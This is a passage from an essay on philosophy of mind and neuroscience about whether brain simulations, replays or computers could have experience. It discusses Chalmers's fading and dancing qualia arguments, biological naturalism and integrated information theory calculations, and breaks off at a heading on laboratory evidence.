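The reply does not explain why anyone should expect the pipes to have experiences. Chalmers addresses this with what he calls causal topology, the pattern in which a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. A property is an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Such changes include moving or stretching the system, swapping a small part for another that does the same job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

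Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air, but it isn't flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Searle's examples of a storm, fire and milk all depend on particular materials, as a hurricane depends on air, so Chalmers agrees that simulating them does not produce them.

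Addition is the usual example of something a simulation actually does, rather than just describes. But Searle says that a computer that prints "4" doesn't know that the symbol means four, so one could say that a calculator, real or simulated, adds only because people read its symbols as numbers. Experience can't depend on a reader, since a headache hurts even if nobody interprets it.

Learning is a better example. Suppose a simulated rat controls a robot in a maze and reaches the end faster each day. It has learned the maze, however anyone interprets the numbers in the computer. Chalmers counts learning, belief and perception as psychological properties, which are defined by their causes and effects, so they survive any change that preserves the causal pattern. He doesn't think experience can be defined this way, because having an experience means having a certain feeling rather than playing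 a certain role. He therefore needs a separate argument that experience depends on the causal pattern, as learning does, and not on the material, as digestion does.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives that argument in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He credits Pylyshyn's 1980 paper and several others with earlier versions of the thought experiment. His argument is a reductio that starts by supposing, contrary to his own view, that a system of silicon chips with exactly the same functional organization as a person's brain would have no experience.

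A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip. The chip detects the electrical and chemical signals that reach it, computes what the neuron would have done, and sends the appropriate signals to the neighbouring cells. The surgeon then replaces the neuron next to it. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need converters only where they meet living cells. She continues until no neurons are left. The person behaves normally throughout. At every stage, when he watches a basketball game, he talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms.

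Chalmers supposes that the person, whom he calls Joe, has normal experiences at the start and none at the end. If they vanish all at once, replacing a single neuron, or even a few molecules of one, can remove Joe's whole visual field. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because no known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that. The alternative is that the experiences fade. Halfway through, Joe might see pale pink uniforms but insist that they are bright red, or feel only a twinge but complain of a throbbing headache. He thinks clearly and his brain processes information as well as ever, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experiences probably don't fade.

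In 1992, Searle suggested that a patient whose neurons are being replaced by chips might realise that he is going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could produce the new belief that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and the chips are doing what the other neurons used to do. This reply works against anyone who accepts that a belief can't change unless something changes in how the brain functions.

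The fading argument doesn't rule out that the chips produce different experiences, such as blue where the neurons produced red. Chalmers argues that if the experience changes from red to blue over the whole series, two stages must differ by no more than a tenth of the brain but have noticeably different experiences. The surgeon installs the chips for that tenth next to the living neurons, with a switch that determines which of the two is connected to the rest of the brain. When she flips it, the colour the person experiences changes. But the rest of his brain receives the same signals as before, so he doesn't notice, even if she flips the switch repeatedly while he stares at an apple. Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" and finds it even less believable than fading.

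Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, replies that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change in such a case. Dietrich (1998) also argues that the dancing qualia argument fails, and that the gap in it can't be closed. They have a point, because the set-up guarantees that the person will report no change whether or not his experience changes, so his report isn't evidence. The argument depends on the premise that a rational, attentive person can notice any large change in experience. This is generally true in ordinary life, where the brain's processing changes along with the experience, but nobody has observed a case in which only the brain's material changes. Chalmers claims to have shown only that his view is more plausible than the alternatives.

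Defenders of the signal claim can also use the switch. Suppose the second circuit contains a replay device instead of chips, and the person is looking at the same apple as when the recording was made. The device sends the rest of the brain the signals it would have received anyway, so he again notices nothing. If this shows that his experience hasn't changed, then experience survives the replay of a tenth of the brain, and perhaps of the whole brain, one tenth at a time. Chalmers can answer that his premise covers only people whose mechanisms are unimpaired, which is why he excludes patients who deny that they are blind. A person whose colour circuit is replaying a recording is impaired too, since he would still see a red apple, or say that he did, if someone swapped it for a green one. But this answer makes his experience of the red apple depend on how he would respond to a green one, which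 is the same difficulty that the idle clamp raised.

### Could anything else do a neuron's work?

A common objection to the replacement argument is that no chip could match a living neuron in every relevant respect. Besides firing, a neuron changes its synapses with use, consumes oxygen and glucose, and exchanges substances with the glial cells around it. Some critics say that Chalmers assumes that chips and neurons are equivalent, which is what he is trying to prove.

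If the chip lacks something that affects other cells, those cells will behave differently and the brain's organization will change. Chalmers accepts that his principle, which covers only systems with the same organization, would then not apply to the chip. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature under which only neurons, glia and similar cells could have the organization that consciousness requires. The principle would then be true, but it would give no reason to expect experience in a computer.

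A neuron might instead do something that matters for experience but has no effect on other cells. A chip could then match all of the neuron's effects on other cells and still leave out what matters. The fading argument is aimed at this possibility, and it is not circular here, because Chalmers assumes only that the chip has the same effects on its neighbours, not that it contributes the same to experience.

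A simulation doesn't need to deliver real chemicals to living cells, because the neighbouring cells are simulated too, but it does need to include everything that affects the firing. The forum post *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* distinguishes a simulation of every atom in a brain from a coarser one that an ordinary computer might run, and argues that neither would have the brain's experience. The objection that a simulation leaves out details applies only to the coarser one. Chalmers responds that brains are noisy, so a simulation only has to behave as the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different, rather than predict exactly what the brain will do.

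To extend the replacement argument from a head full of chips to a single processor running a program, Chalmers imagines small demons doing the neurons' work. He then replaces two neighbouring demons with one that does both jobs, and repeats this until a single demon updates the whole system's states, which might be written as marks on paper. A processor with a memory is much like that demon.

A single demon would have to be very fast, however. A processor that updated one neuron every nanosecond would need 86 seconds to go once through a brain's 86 billion neurons. If each pass advanced the simulation by a millisecond, it would run 86,000 times slower than the brain. Nobody could switch such a slow circuit into a living brain without disrupting it. Chalmers suggests slowing the rest of the system to match, which leaves only the possibility that speed itself affects experience. He thinks it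 would be arbitrary if speed mattered when nothing else about the implementation did.

### The case for living matter

Biological naturalists believe that experience depends on causal powers of living brains that computation alone doesn't supply. Searle holds that mental states are as biological as lactation. But he thinks Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and so might an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours. He says whether they would is a question for scientists, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

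The neuroscientist Anil Seth defended a version of biological naturalism in a 2025 paper. Kanai and Ma, who cite it, list the features that might matter on this view: neurons, glia, metabolism, membranes, neurotransmitters, and the way an organism maintains itself. Self-maintenance shows the contrast with a computer most clearly. A living neuron keeps its resting voltage by using energy to pump ions across its membrane. If the energy runs out, the voltage runs down and the cell eventually dies. In the equation from Izhikevich and Edelman's model, the resting voltage vᵣ is a constant. A programmer could add pumps, an energy supply and cell death, but the computer would keep working even if every simulated cell died. A biological naturalist would therefore say that the program only describes self-maintenance, as a simulated storm only describes a storm.

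One reason to take the view seriously is that every known subject of experience is alive. Many experiences, such as hunger, thirst and pain, also concern the state of the body. But every known subject also has a nervous system with a complicated organization, so the correlation can't show whether life or organization matters. Under an anaesthetic, experience fades even though neurons stay alive and keep maintaining themselves, so living neurons aren't enough for experience, although they could still be necessary.

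Kanai and Ma say that a biological naturalist has to explain what the living material contributes. If nothing else could make the same contribution, they argue, the simulation fails, but if something else could, the difference in material doesn't settle whether the simulation has experience. This demand is fair, but biological naturalists can likewise ask functionalists why any pattern of causes should be accompanied by experience, which functionalists haven't explained either.

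### An argument that starts from experience

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, which many people on both sides share. They argue that physicalists can't explain how matter gives rise to experience. They instead treat experience as the basic reality and the physical world as its outward appearance, a position they call Biological Idealism.

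Bekkers and Ciaunica compare reality to an ocean. Inanimate objects are ripples on its surface, while a living organism is a whirlpool that keeps itself going. Each whirlpool is a separate subject, with a boundary between it and the rest of the ocean, and looks to an outside observer like a body with a metabolism. They therefore take self-maintaining life, or autopoiesis, to be the necessary physical sign of a subject. They apply this to artificial intelligence, but it would also rule out a perfect simulation of a brain as a subject, since a computer doesn't maintain itself as an organism does.

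Someone could accept the comparison of mind to an ocean and still reject the conclusion, because the comparison illustrates a link between subjects and living things but doesn't establish one. Another idealist might count a self-sustaining computation as a whirlpool, and so as a subject.

The argument also uses "experience" to mean both what it is like to see or feel something, which is the familiar sense, and the process of living through events, which continues even in dreamless sleep. Bekkers and Ciaunica define consciousness by the process of living, so it follows almost immediately that a computer isn't conscious. But the disagreement about simulated brains is about what it is like to see or feel. They reply that if a machine had that kind of experience without being alive, the experience would be so unlike ours that it would need a different word. Using a new word wouldn't settle whether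 there was something it was like to be the machine.

Their view also doesn't settle whether the participant who saw the green light sees green during the replay. She stays alive while the clamps control her neurons, so by their definition she is still a conscious subject, but she could be conscious without seeing green.

### Simulating, implementing, realizing and duplicating

Kanai and Ma ask what a simulation would need to have in common with a brain if experience depends on organization, a premise they don't try to prove. To answer this, they define four often-confused relations between physical systems.

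In an external simulation, an observer interprets the states of one system as representing the states of another. Meteorologists, for example, read some of the numbers in a climate model as air pressure and others as temperature. The interpretation depends on the observer, so the same numbers could represent something else to someone with a different purpose.

To implement a circuit, a device must do more than match one recorded run of it. The circuit with the two variables x and y has four possible states and two possible inputs, so it has eight rules. When it receives one pulse at the start and none afterwards, it uses only three of them. A recording of both variables during that run does not determine the other five rules, each of which could lead to any of the four states. The recording therefore fits 4⁵ = 1,024 different sets of rules, so matching it does not show that a device implemented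 this circuit rather than one of the 1,023 others.

Intrinsic realization also requires that the states be the system's own, not groupings chosen by an observer. In Kanai and Ma's terms, each state must make a difference to what the system does and how it responds to interference. Chalmers's device that always outputs zero fails this requirement. An observer can use the device's list of past inputs to sort its states into "the last number was prime" and "the last number wasn't prime", but the device behaves the same way in both cases.

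The present state, together with the input and any interference, must also determine the next state. In the circuit of three neurons, for example, "two neurons firing" can't be one of the circuit's own states in this sense, because what happens next depends on which two are firing. With no new input, one neuron fires at the next tick if A and B are firing now, but none does if A and C are.

A duplicate of a brain must be made of the same material as the original and organized in the same way, so a second living brain could be a duplicate but a computer couldn't. Kanai and Ma think people often conclude that a simulation is only a description because it isn't a duplicate, overlooking the possibility that it realizes the brain's organization in another material.

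These definitions separate the different copies of the three-neuron circuit:

| Copy of the circuit | Implements its computation? | Intrinsically realizes it? | Duplicates the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording in a file | no | no | no |
| Replay in living neurons | no | no | no, despite the same material |
| Simulation on an ordinary computer | yes | disputed | no |
| Second circuit of living neurons with the same connections | yes | yes | yes |

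### What follows if experience depends on organization

Kanai and Ma then prove a conditional result. Let K(P) be the intrinsic organization of a physical system P: its own states, how they change under each input and interference, and what measurements of its parts would show. Suppose that some feature of experience, Q, depends only on this organization, so that

Q(P) = F(K(P))

for some rule F that gives the same result for any two systems with the same organization. If a simulation M intrinsically realizes the relevant organization of a brain B, then K(M) and K(B) have the same structure, and so Q(M) = Q(B). The simulation has the same feature of experience as the brain.

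The proof is short because its conclusion follows directly from the definition and the assumption, as Kanai and Ma acknowledge. They don't claim to have shown that experience depends on organization, or that any existing computer has the right organization. They also leave open why organization should come with experience.

No simulation would match a brain exactly, so the argument also has an approximate version. Suppose we could measure how much two systems differ in organization and in experience, and the difference in experience were never more than L times the difference in organization. If the organizations differed by less than ε, the experiences would then differ by less than Lε. Nobody knows how to make these measurements or what L would be, and L may not exist. If experience began abruptly once a brain's activity passed some threshold, a tiny error near the threshold could determine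 whether there was any experience at all, and no fixed L would cover that case.

The formal framework covers only deterministic systems that have a finite number of states and change in discrete steps. Kanai and Ma also don't say which level of description counts. A brain is organized at the level of molecules, neurons and whole regions, and a simulation might match its organization at one level but not the others. Integrated information theory has a rule for choosing the level, and according to that theory even a perfect simulation can lack the brain's experience.

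Kanai and Ma conclude that someone who denies experience to a simulation must identify the structure it lacks. This is a good answer to anyone who only repeats that simulated water isn't wet, but it has less force against a biological naturalist, who can name metabolism. Kanai and Ma would then include metabolism in the organization that the simulation has to realize. This protects their result but makes it less informative, because the more of the brain's biology they count as organization, the less their claim that organization is enough differs from the claim that the simulation has to be alive.

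### A brain on an ordinary processor

One entry in the table is disputed. A program that simulates neurons A, B and C stores a 0 or a 1 in memory for each one. Someone might say that these numbers only stand for neurons, and that nothing in the machine acts on anything else the way A acts on C.

But each stored number is a physical state, such as the charge in a tiny capacitor. To update C, the processor reads the memory cells for A and B, and their charges affect the voltages in its adding circuit, which determine the charge it puts in the cell for C. If an engineer changed the charge in A's cell just before the processor read it, C's cell could end up in a different state. This is ordinary cause and effect, and it would happen even if nobody knew that the cells represented neurons. Chalmers makes this point against Searle, arguing that although a program on paper is just a set of symbols,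 the circuits and voltages in a running computer "push each other around" much as neurons do.

*Algorithmic Causality* (2019), a blog post about Chalmers's paper, objects that a numerical computation has an entirely different causality from the brain. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, likewise argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it. The chain of causes is certainly different, because A's memory cell never acts directly on C's. Every influence passes through the processor and depends on stored instructions. But this alone doesn't show that the causal pattern is different. A neuron also affects its neighbours through intermediate steps, and Chalmers allows one kind of link to replace another.

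The shared processor is a more serious difference. If its adding circuit breaks, every simulated synapse fails at once, but no single adding circuit serves all the synapses in a brain. Whether this matters depends on which kinds of interference count. The computer and the brain can respond alike if experimenters may interfere only with the parts that correspond to neurons, but they respond differently if experimenters may interfere with any part of the machine. Kanai and Ma say that the system's own organization should determine which interferences count, but the test was meant to reveal that organization.

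Memory raises a similar problem. Kanai and Ma describe a machine with one register for x and another for y, which update each other at every tick, and they accept that this machine realizes their two-variable circuit. They compare it with an "unfolded" circuit, which has a separate component for the value of y at each tick and uses each component only once. The two give the same outputs for any input up to a fixed length. But an experimenter can hold y at 1 in the first machine by fixing one register, while in the unfolded circuit she would have to fix a series of components. The unfolded circuit has no lasting part that feeds back on itself, so if experience requires such a part, the circuit would not have experience.

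An ordinary program can resemble either machine. A programmer may overwrite y at each step, or store each new value at a new address to keep a history. It would be strange if a simulated brain had experiences in the first case but not in the second. A functionalist could say that y is whichever cell the program is currently using. The machine stores that cell's address and uses it to find the value, so y isn't merely an observer's label. But she would then be describing the computer's program rather than its hardware, and she needs a reason to think that this level of description matters for experience. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a conventional computer could realize a brain's organization.

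An engineer could avoid these problems by building a chip with a separate physical unit for each neuron and a separate connection for each synapse. No central processor would handle all the interactions, and each unit would keep the same role throughout. A functionalist would have more reason to expect experience in such a chip than in a conventional computer solving the same equations. A biological naturalist who thinks experience requires metabolism would see no more reason to expect it in the chip, because neither machine is alive.

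## What integrated information theory calculates for replays and simulations

According to integrated information theory (IIT), how a machine is wired matters to whether it has experience, for reasons unrelated to metabolism. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2004 and has revised it several times since. The theory identifies experience with a physical system's causal power over itself and includes a procedure for measuring that power. Anyone who knows exactly how a small system works can therefore calculate what the theory implies about it, whether it is a living circuit, a replay or a simulation.

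### From experience to a transition table

*Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that experience exists, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain or from behaviour. It proposes that every experience has five properties, and calls these claims axioms. Each axiom has a corresponding postulate, a requirement that the physical basis of an experience must meet.

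| Property | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: its physical basis must |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for the one who has it | make a difference to itself |
| Information | is this experience and not another | be in a state that picks out a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | is a single whole | have causes and effects that its separate parts would not have |
| Exclusion | has definite limits | consist of a definite set of parts |
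| Composition | has a structure | contain groups of parts whose causes and effects overlap |

The postulates all concern cause-effect power, a system's ability to affect and be affected by itself. To measure it, an experimenter puts the system in each of its possible states, including any that it would never enter on its own, and notes how often each next state follows. The results form a transition table. A recording of the system's ordinary activity wouldn't be enough.

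### A loop of two units

Suppose two units, A and B, can each be on (1) or off (0), and at every tick each takes the other's previous state. If A starts on and B starts off, they swap states at every tick. An experimenter records this, then replays it with a device that sets both units to their recorded states. At the tick shown below, the recording has A off and B on. For comparison, the last column shows two unconnected units that keep their states.

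| A and B now | Next state in the loop | Next state in the replay | Next state without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Effective information measures how much difference the present state makes to the next one when an experimenter puts the system in each possible state equally often. The loop's four states lead to four different next states, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In the replay, all four states lead to the same next state, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the experimenter doesn't set the units, the loop and the replay both go from 1, 0 to 0, 1.

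The unconnected units also have 2 bits, so effective information can't be the whole measure. To test for integration, the experimenter cuts every connection between A and B and gives each unit a random signal in place of the missing one. The loop's next state is then random regardless of its present state, so the loop loses both bits. The unconnected units keep theirs because there was nothing to cut, which shows that only the loop has power as a whole that its parts lack.

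This calculation is a simplified substitute for IIT's phi. It averages over all states and includes only effects, while phi depends on the system's current state and also includes its causes. Marshall and colleagues use two versions of phi. The first, φₛ, measures how much of its power over itself a system would lose if it were cut at its weakest point. A set of units with a higher φₛ than any overlapping set is called a complex, and only a complex has experience. The second, Φ, adds up the contributions of all the groups of units within a complex and of the relations among them, and is meant to measure the amount of experience.

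*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) gives values of φₛ for networks of three noisy units. In one network, the units form a ring and each copies the unit before it. The published value is what one gets if each unit copies correctly three times out of four. When all three units are on, the chance that they are all on at the next tick is p = (3/4)³ = 27/64. Separating one unit from the other two breaks two of the three connections. If coin tosses replace the two missing signals, the chance falls to q = 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/16. The effect side of the calculation is then

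φₛ = p · log₂(p/q) = 27/64 · log₂(9/4) ≈ 0.49

The cause side gives the same number because the ring is symmetrical. If the three units form separate loops, a cut between the loops changes nothing, so p = q and φₛ = 0. When all the units are on, the two networks give the same probabilities for the next tick, because every unit copies one that is on. If a clamp held all three units on, p and q would both be 1, and φₛ would again be 0.

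### Replays, idle clamps and silent neurons

Gidon and colleagues concluded that, according to IIT, their participant would stop experiencing green as soon as the clamps took over her neurons. This is because, as in the two-unit loop, once the replay starts, changing the state of one neuron makes no difference to what the others do next.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on IIT and free will, describes two identical rows of dominoes that start to fall at the same moment. Each fall predicts the next fall in both rows, but causes only the one in its own row. In a replay, a spike in neuron a still predicts the spike that follows in c, as it did in the original recording, but preventing the first spike would no longer prevent the second.

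The same reasoning applies to the idle clamp that Gidon and colleagues simulated. The clamp injects no current, but it changes what would happen if an experimenter silenced a neuron, and the transition table includes that outcome. The theory therefore implies that switching on the clamp ends the experience.

A real amplifier needs a moment to react, so an experimenter who measured transitions over an even shorter time would find that the neurons still affected one another. But IIT uses whichever timescale gives the highest φₛ, and Marshall and colleagues expect that timescale to match the resolution of human perception, which is far slower than an amplifier's reaction. An amplifier and its neuron also affect each other, so each pair might form a tiny complex. The pairs wouldn't form one complex together, though, so there would be no single experience of a green light.

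IIT also implies that if part of the cortex falls completely silent for a moment, it can still support an experience if its neurons are intact, but not if a drug has disabled them. Marshall and colleagues call the intact neurons inactive, because they could fire, and the disabled ones inactivated, because they can't. The firing pattern is the same in both cases because no neurons fire. The theory therefore contradicts the signal claim in two ways, because it allows the same signals with different experiences and an experience with no signals at all.

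Testing this prediction would be difficult. A person can't report an experience without neurons firing somewhere. If the still-active parts of the brain produce the report, they need some way to get information about the silent parts. A later report would depend on a memory, which neurons could hardly have helped to form while silent.

### Why count what never happens?

Unused possibilities matter in IIT because of its information axiom. Seeing green is a specific experience partly because it isn't an experience of red, darkness or anything else. Tononi and his colleagues infer that the physical basis of an experience must also have alternatives, since a unit that can't be off makes no difference by being on.

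This gives IIT an advantage over theories in which only the causes actually operating matter. Those theories have trouble explaining how the silent neurons contribute when the five-neuron network responds to red. According to IIT, a silent neuron contributes because it could have fired, and its silence has different effects from a spike.

The disadvantage is that experience then depends on things that don't happen, which is a complaint Maudlin made about computational theories. IIT's proponents can deny that this violates his supervenience claim, because they define physical existence as cause-effect power. For them, a brain with the clamp on differs physically from one with the clamp off, even if every ion moves in the same way. Their position is consistent, but Maudlin meant physical activity, and his puzzle about how an idle part could affect a toothache remains.

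Marshall and colleagues also give evidence from the brain. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but isn't essential for experience, which they attribute to its wiring, largely separate modules with signals running one way. During some seizures, neurons fire together across large regions of the brain and the person loses consciousness. The neurons are still connected, but the brain has far fewer states available to it. A brain-stimulation index developed from the theory also distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients.

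These facts are evidence against the idea that more firing always means more experience. They are weaker evidence that unused possibilities matter, because the actual activity differs too. A seizure changes which neurons spike and when, as well as what they could have done instead. Only something like an idle clamp would change what the neurons could have done without changing what they actually do.

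### Four units and the computer that simulates them

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch applied the theory to a computer that simulates a brain down to its synapses. They wrote that the computer would not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star would not bend the space around it. They suspected that the computer would break up into many complexes, each with very little phi, but they didn't do the calculation.

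Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, did the calculation for a very small target system of four interacting on-off units, P, Q, R and S. They also designed a basic stored-program computer that simulates the four units exactly. The computer is built from the same sort of simple units, so the same procedure works for both.

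The computer stores the target's present state in four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′. Other registers contain the program, which encodes the target's transition table. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among its inputs, combines the stored state with the program to find the next state. Buffer units hold the result until a clock lets the data registers change. Each step of the target takes eight updates of the computer. The data registers go through the same sequence of states as P, Q, R and S for as long as the machine runs.

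| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each step of the target | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole system | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | one, containing all four units | 24 small ones |
| Φ | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

The computer as a whole scores zero because of its structure. In an integrated system, every part must affect the rest and be affected by it. The clock controls when the registers change, but nothing in the registers changes the clock, so a cut that blocks effects from the registers on the clock makes no difference. The influences among the simulated units also pass through a shared bottleneck. Only small groups of units with their own feedback, such as those that maintain a memory register, remain integrated.

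Findlay and colleagues then had the computer simulate a different target, four units (W, X, Y and Z) that follow Rule 110, a simple rule for updating a row of cells. The new target's causal structure was very different from the old one's, but the computer's own causal structure stayed much the same when it ran the new program. According to the theory, whatever experience the 24 complexes have is therefore unrelated to what the computer simulates.

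IIT therefore conflicts with computational functionalism even if the simulation is perfect. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) notes that, under IIT, the computer lacks consciousness whatever program it runs. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes this as a disagreement about levels. Many different causal structures can carry out the same algorithm, so describing the algorithm leaves out the structure that IIT measures.

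### Could larger units rescue the computer?

A functionalist might object that Findlay and colleagues looked at the wrong units. P′ is supposed to correspond to P, so she could group the computer's parts into four large units and count eight small updates as one. The theory allows large, slow units, since neurons are made of many molecules. At this scale the simulation seems to match the target exactly. If someone switched P′ at the start of a step, the other registers would change as Q, R and S would after the same change to P.

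Marshall and colleagues reply that a grouping is legitimate only if each large unit is itself integrated. Otherwise, one could build a unified system out of pieces that aren't unified. The multiplexer and the program serve all four registers, so they don't belong naturally to any one of them. They found that the computer still failed to reproduce the target's structure under legitimate groupings.

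The dispute is therefore about what properties the large units must have. Kanai and Ma require that a system's states make a real difference to what it does, as the states of P′ do, but they don't require each part of the system to be integrated in IIT's sense. They regard the calculation as a precise version of the objection that a simulation isn't the real thing, but it refutes their position only if the missing structure matters for experience. Findlay and colleagues infer from IIT's postulates that it does.

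The result also concerns a system of only four units. Marshall and colleagues argue that the same computer design could be extended to simulate a system of any size while its causal structure remained fragmented. This is plausible, because a larger memory doesn't make the clock depend on the registers. But nobody can calculate phi for anything close to the size of a brain. Even 117 units can be divided into two groups in about 8 × 10³⁴ ways, and the researchers could analyse their computer only because its bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Findlay and colleagues are therefore careful about brains, writing that a computer could "possibly even" simulate our neurons without reproducing our experience.

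### Hardware that is wired like a brain

IIT doesn't require living cells. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain that met all of IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. A neuromorphic chip with a separate physical unit for each neuron might therefore have experiences that a conventional computer would lack.

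It is still unknown whether any actual chip qualifies. *Only what exists can cause* explicitly sets neuromorphic and quantum computers aside. Marshall and colleagues propose to model a neuromorphic computer, have it simulate a small target, and compare the two structures. The shortcuts they used for the 117 units don't work without bottlenecks, so they plan to develop approximations and check them on networks small enough for an exact answer.

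They also want to add randomness to both systems, because recent versions of IIT require some indeterminism at the lowest level, where a unit must always have some chance of entering an alternative state. According to IIT, copying the brain's wiring may therefore not be enough to produce experience, though a functionalist would consider this extra requirement irrelevant.

According to IIT, even suitable hardware wouldn't make a replay conscious. If a controller forced every unit on a neuromorphic chip to follow a recording, the transition table would collapse as it did for A and B. Muhlestein's grid of lights might well be a large complex, because each cell directly affects its neighbours. But the structure would come mainly from the rule that every cell follows, which is the same whether or not the grid is emulating Woody, so nothing in IIT suggests that the grid would experience the smell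 of a rose.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an objection to IIT and to any other theory that ties experience to a particular causal structure. They start from the fact that any network with feedback, like Kanai and Ma's two-variable circuit, can be unfolded into one without feedback that gives the same outputs for inputs up to a chosen length. Unfolding one second of a brain's activity, with every neuron updated each millisecond, would take 86 trillion units. That is far too many to build, but the argument only requires that such a network be possible in principle.

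According to IIT, the unfolded network has no phi as a whole, since later units never affect earlier ones. Both it and the original network would press the button when shown green and describe the green in the same words, but the theory implies that only the original has the experience.

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support this. Researchers infer what people experience from what those people say and do. If researchers believe the unfolded network's reports, IIT is false. If they don't, they have no reports that could count against IIT, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory lies outside science. According to *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020), the problem is that the process that supposedly generates consciousness need not correlate with any particular behaviour.

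IIT's proponents accept that unfolding is possible. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three systems that count coins in the same way but have different causal structures. It concludes that an unconscious system could perform any behaviour that a conscious one can, a view summed up in the slogan "being is not doing". The proponents deny that this makes the theory untestable. They argue that each of us knows experience first-hand, and that science should test the theory on healthy adults, who certainly have it. If the theory keeps succeeding there, they say, researchers can apply it to machines, infants and octopuses.

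Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2021 that no one can defend such theories by appealing to first-person experience. A scientist may be certain of her own experience, but she needs reports, or something that earlier reports have validated, to compare it with anyone else's.

Researchers can test IIT in people without unfolding anyone's brain, for example by checking whether experience changes with connectivity during sleep. It is also reasonable to trust people's reports while doubting those of a very different machine, since people have similar brains. But success in people would support IIT's claim about an unfolded network only if the success were explained by causal structure rather than by something that normally accompanies it. The same disagreement arises over a replay, since the participant presses the button either way.

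The unfolding argument also affects some of IIT's opponents. Some functionalists deny experience to a lookup table because of its internal parts, Barnes appeals to actual causes, and biological naturalists deny experience to a perfect simulation. All of them distinguish between systems that behave alike, so anyone who accepts the argument without restriction would have to reject all three positions.

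### Recent tests and criticism

In 2025, a collaboration published experiments it had designed to test IIT against the global neuronal workspace theory. The two theories' supporters had made different predictions about where in the brain the activity linked to an experience should appear, how long it should last and which regions should communicate. The Transmitter's *Brain Inspired 211 transcript* (2025) describes the results as mixed, with neither theory fully falsified. The experiments provide little evidence about replays or simulations, because they didn't measure phi and because a theory could be right about the location of experience in the cortex but wrong about the importance of unused possibilities.

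In the same year, a group of critics argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that IIT is unscientific because its core claims are untestable even in principle. Erik Hoel, who had earlier worked with Tononi on the theory, argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) that a theory of consciousness must be both falsifiable and non-trivial. He argues that theories based on causal structure fail this test, and that many theories based on function also fail it. For instance, if a theory identifies experience with the behaviour that researchers use to detect it, their results could never conflict with the theory. If Hoel is right, the problem of testing IIT does not support computational functionalism.

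Another objection is that some simple systems have a large phi under the theory. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson, a computer scientist, considers a flat square grid of XOR gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. He estimates that a grid of n gates has a phi of about √n, so a million gates would have a phi of about 1,000. The same gates in a single line would have a small phi that is roughly the same however many there are. Tononi accepts that the grid is conscious. Aaronson gives him credit for accepting what the theory implies, but thinks this conclusion counts against it.

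Tononi can say that intuition misleads people about grids, because it isn't a reliable guide to which systems have experiences. But then he can't rely much on the intuition that a replay or a conventional computer lacks experience. Those conclusions have to rest on the theory, and so on its axioms and postulates.

Many people will accept most of the axioms, but the step to the postulates is harder to justify. An experience can have a property that its physical basis lacks. Seeing red doesn't require red neurons, for example, so an experience that is a single whole may not require a causally irreducible system. The exclusion postulate is also open to doubt, because an experience could have definite limits without belonging to whichever set of units has the most phi. If the postulates are wrong, the calculation by Findlay and colleagues still shows that the target and the computer have different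 causal structures, but not that they differ in experience.

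## Laboratory evidence on electrical signals and experience

Neuroscientists have induced artificial activity in living brains for decades, and some of the people involved could describe what they experienced. Experimenters have replayed single spikes, made blind people see letters and reactivated memories in mice, but nobody has replayed the activity of a whole brain.

### A replayed spike in a squid

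*Transmission by presynaptic spike-like depolarization in the squid giant synapse* (Llinás, Sugimori and Simon, 1982) reports the squid experiment that Gidon and colleagues cite as an example of a replayed spike. The synapse is so large that researchers can put electrodes into the cells on both sides of it. The method also let Llinás and colleagues measure the calcium current that triggers neurotransmitter release. The calcium enters while the spike is falling, as an earlier model of the synapse had predicted.

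The experiment supports an assumption of the replay thought experiment, that a synapse passes on a forced spike about as well as a natural one. But the experimenters controlled only the sending cell, leaving the receiving cell free to respond. In a whole-brain replay, a clamp would also control the receiving cell, so the transmission that Llinás and colleagues measured would no longer affect when that cell fired.

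### Spots of light and letters

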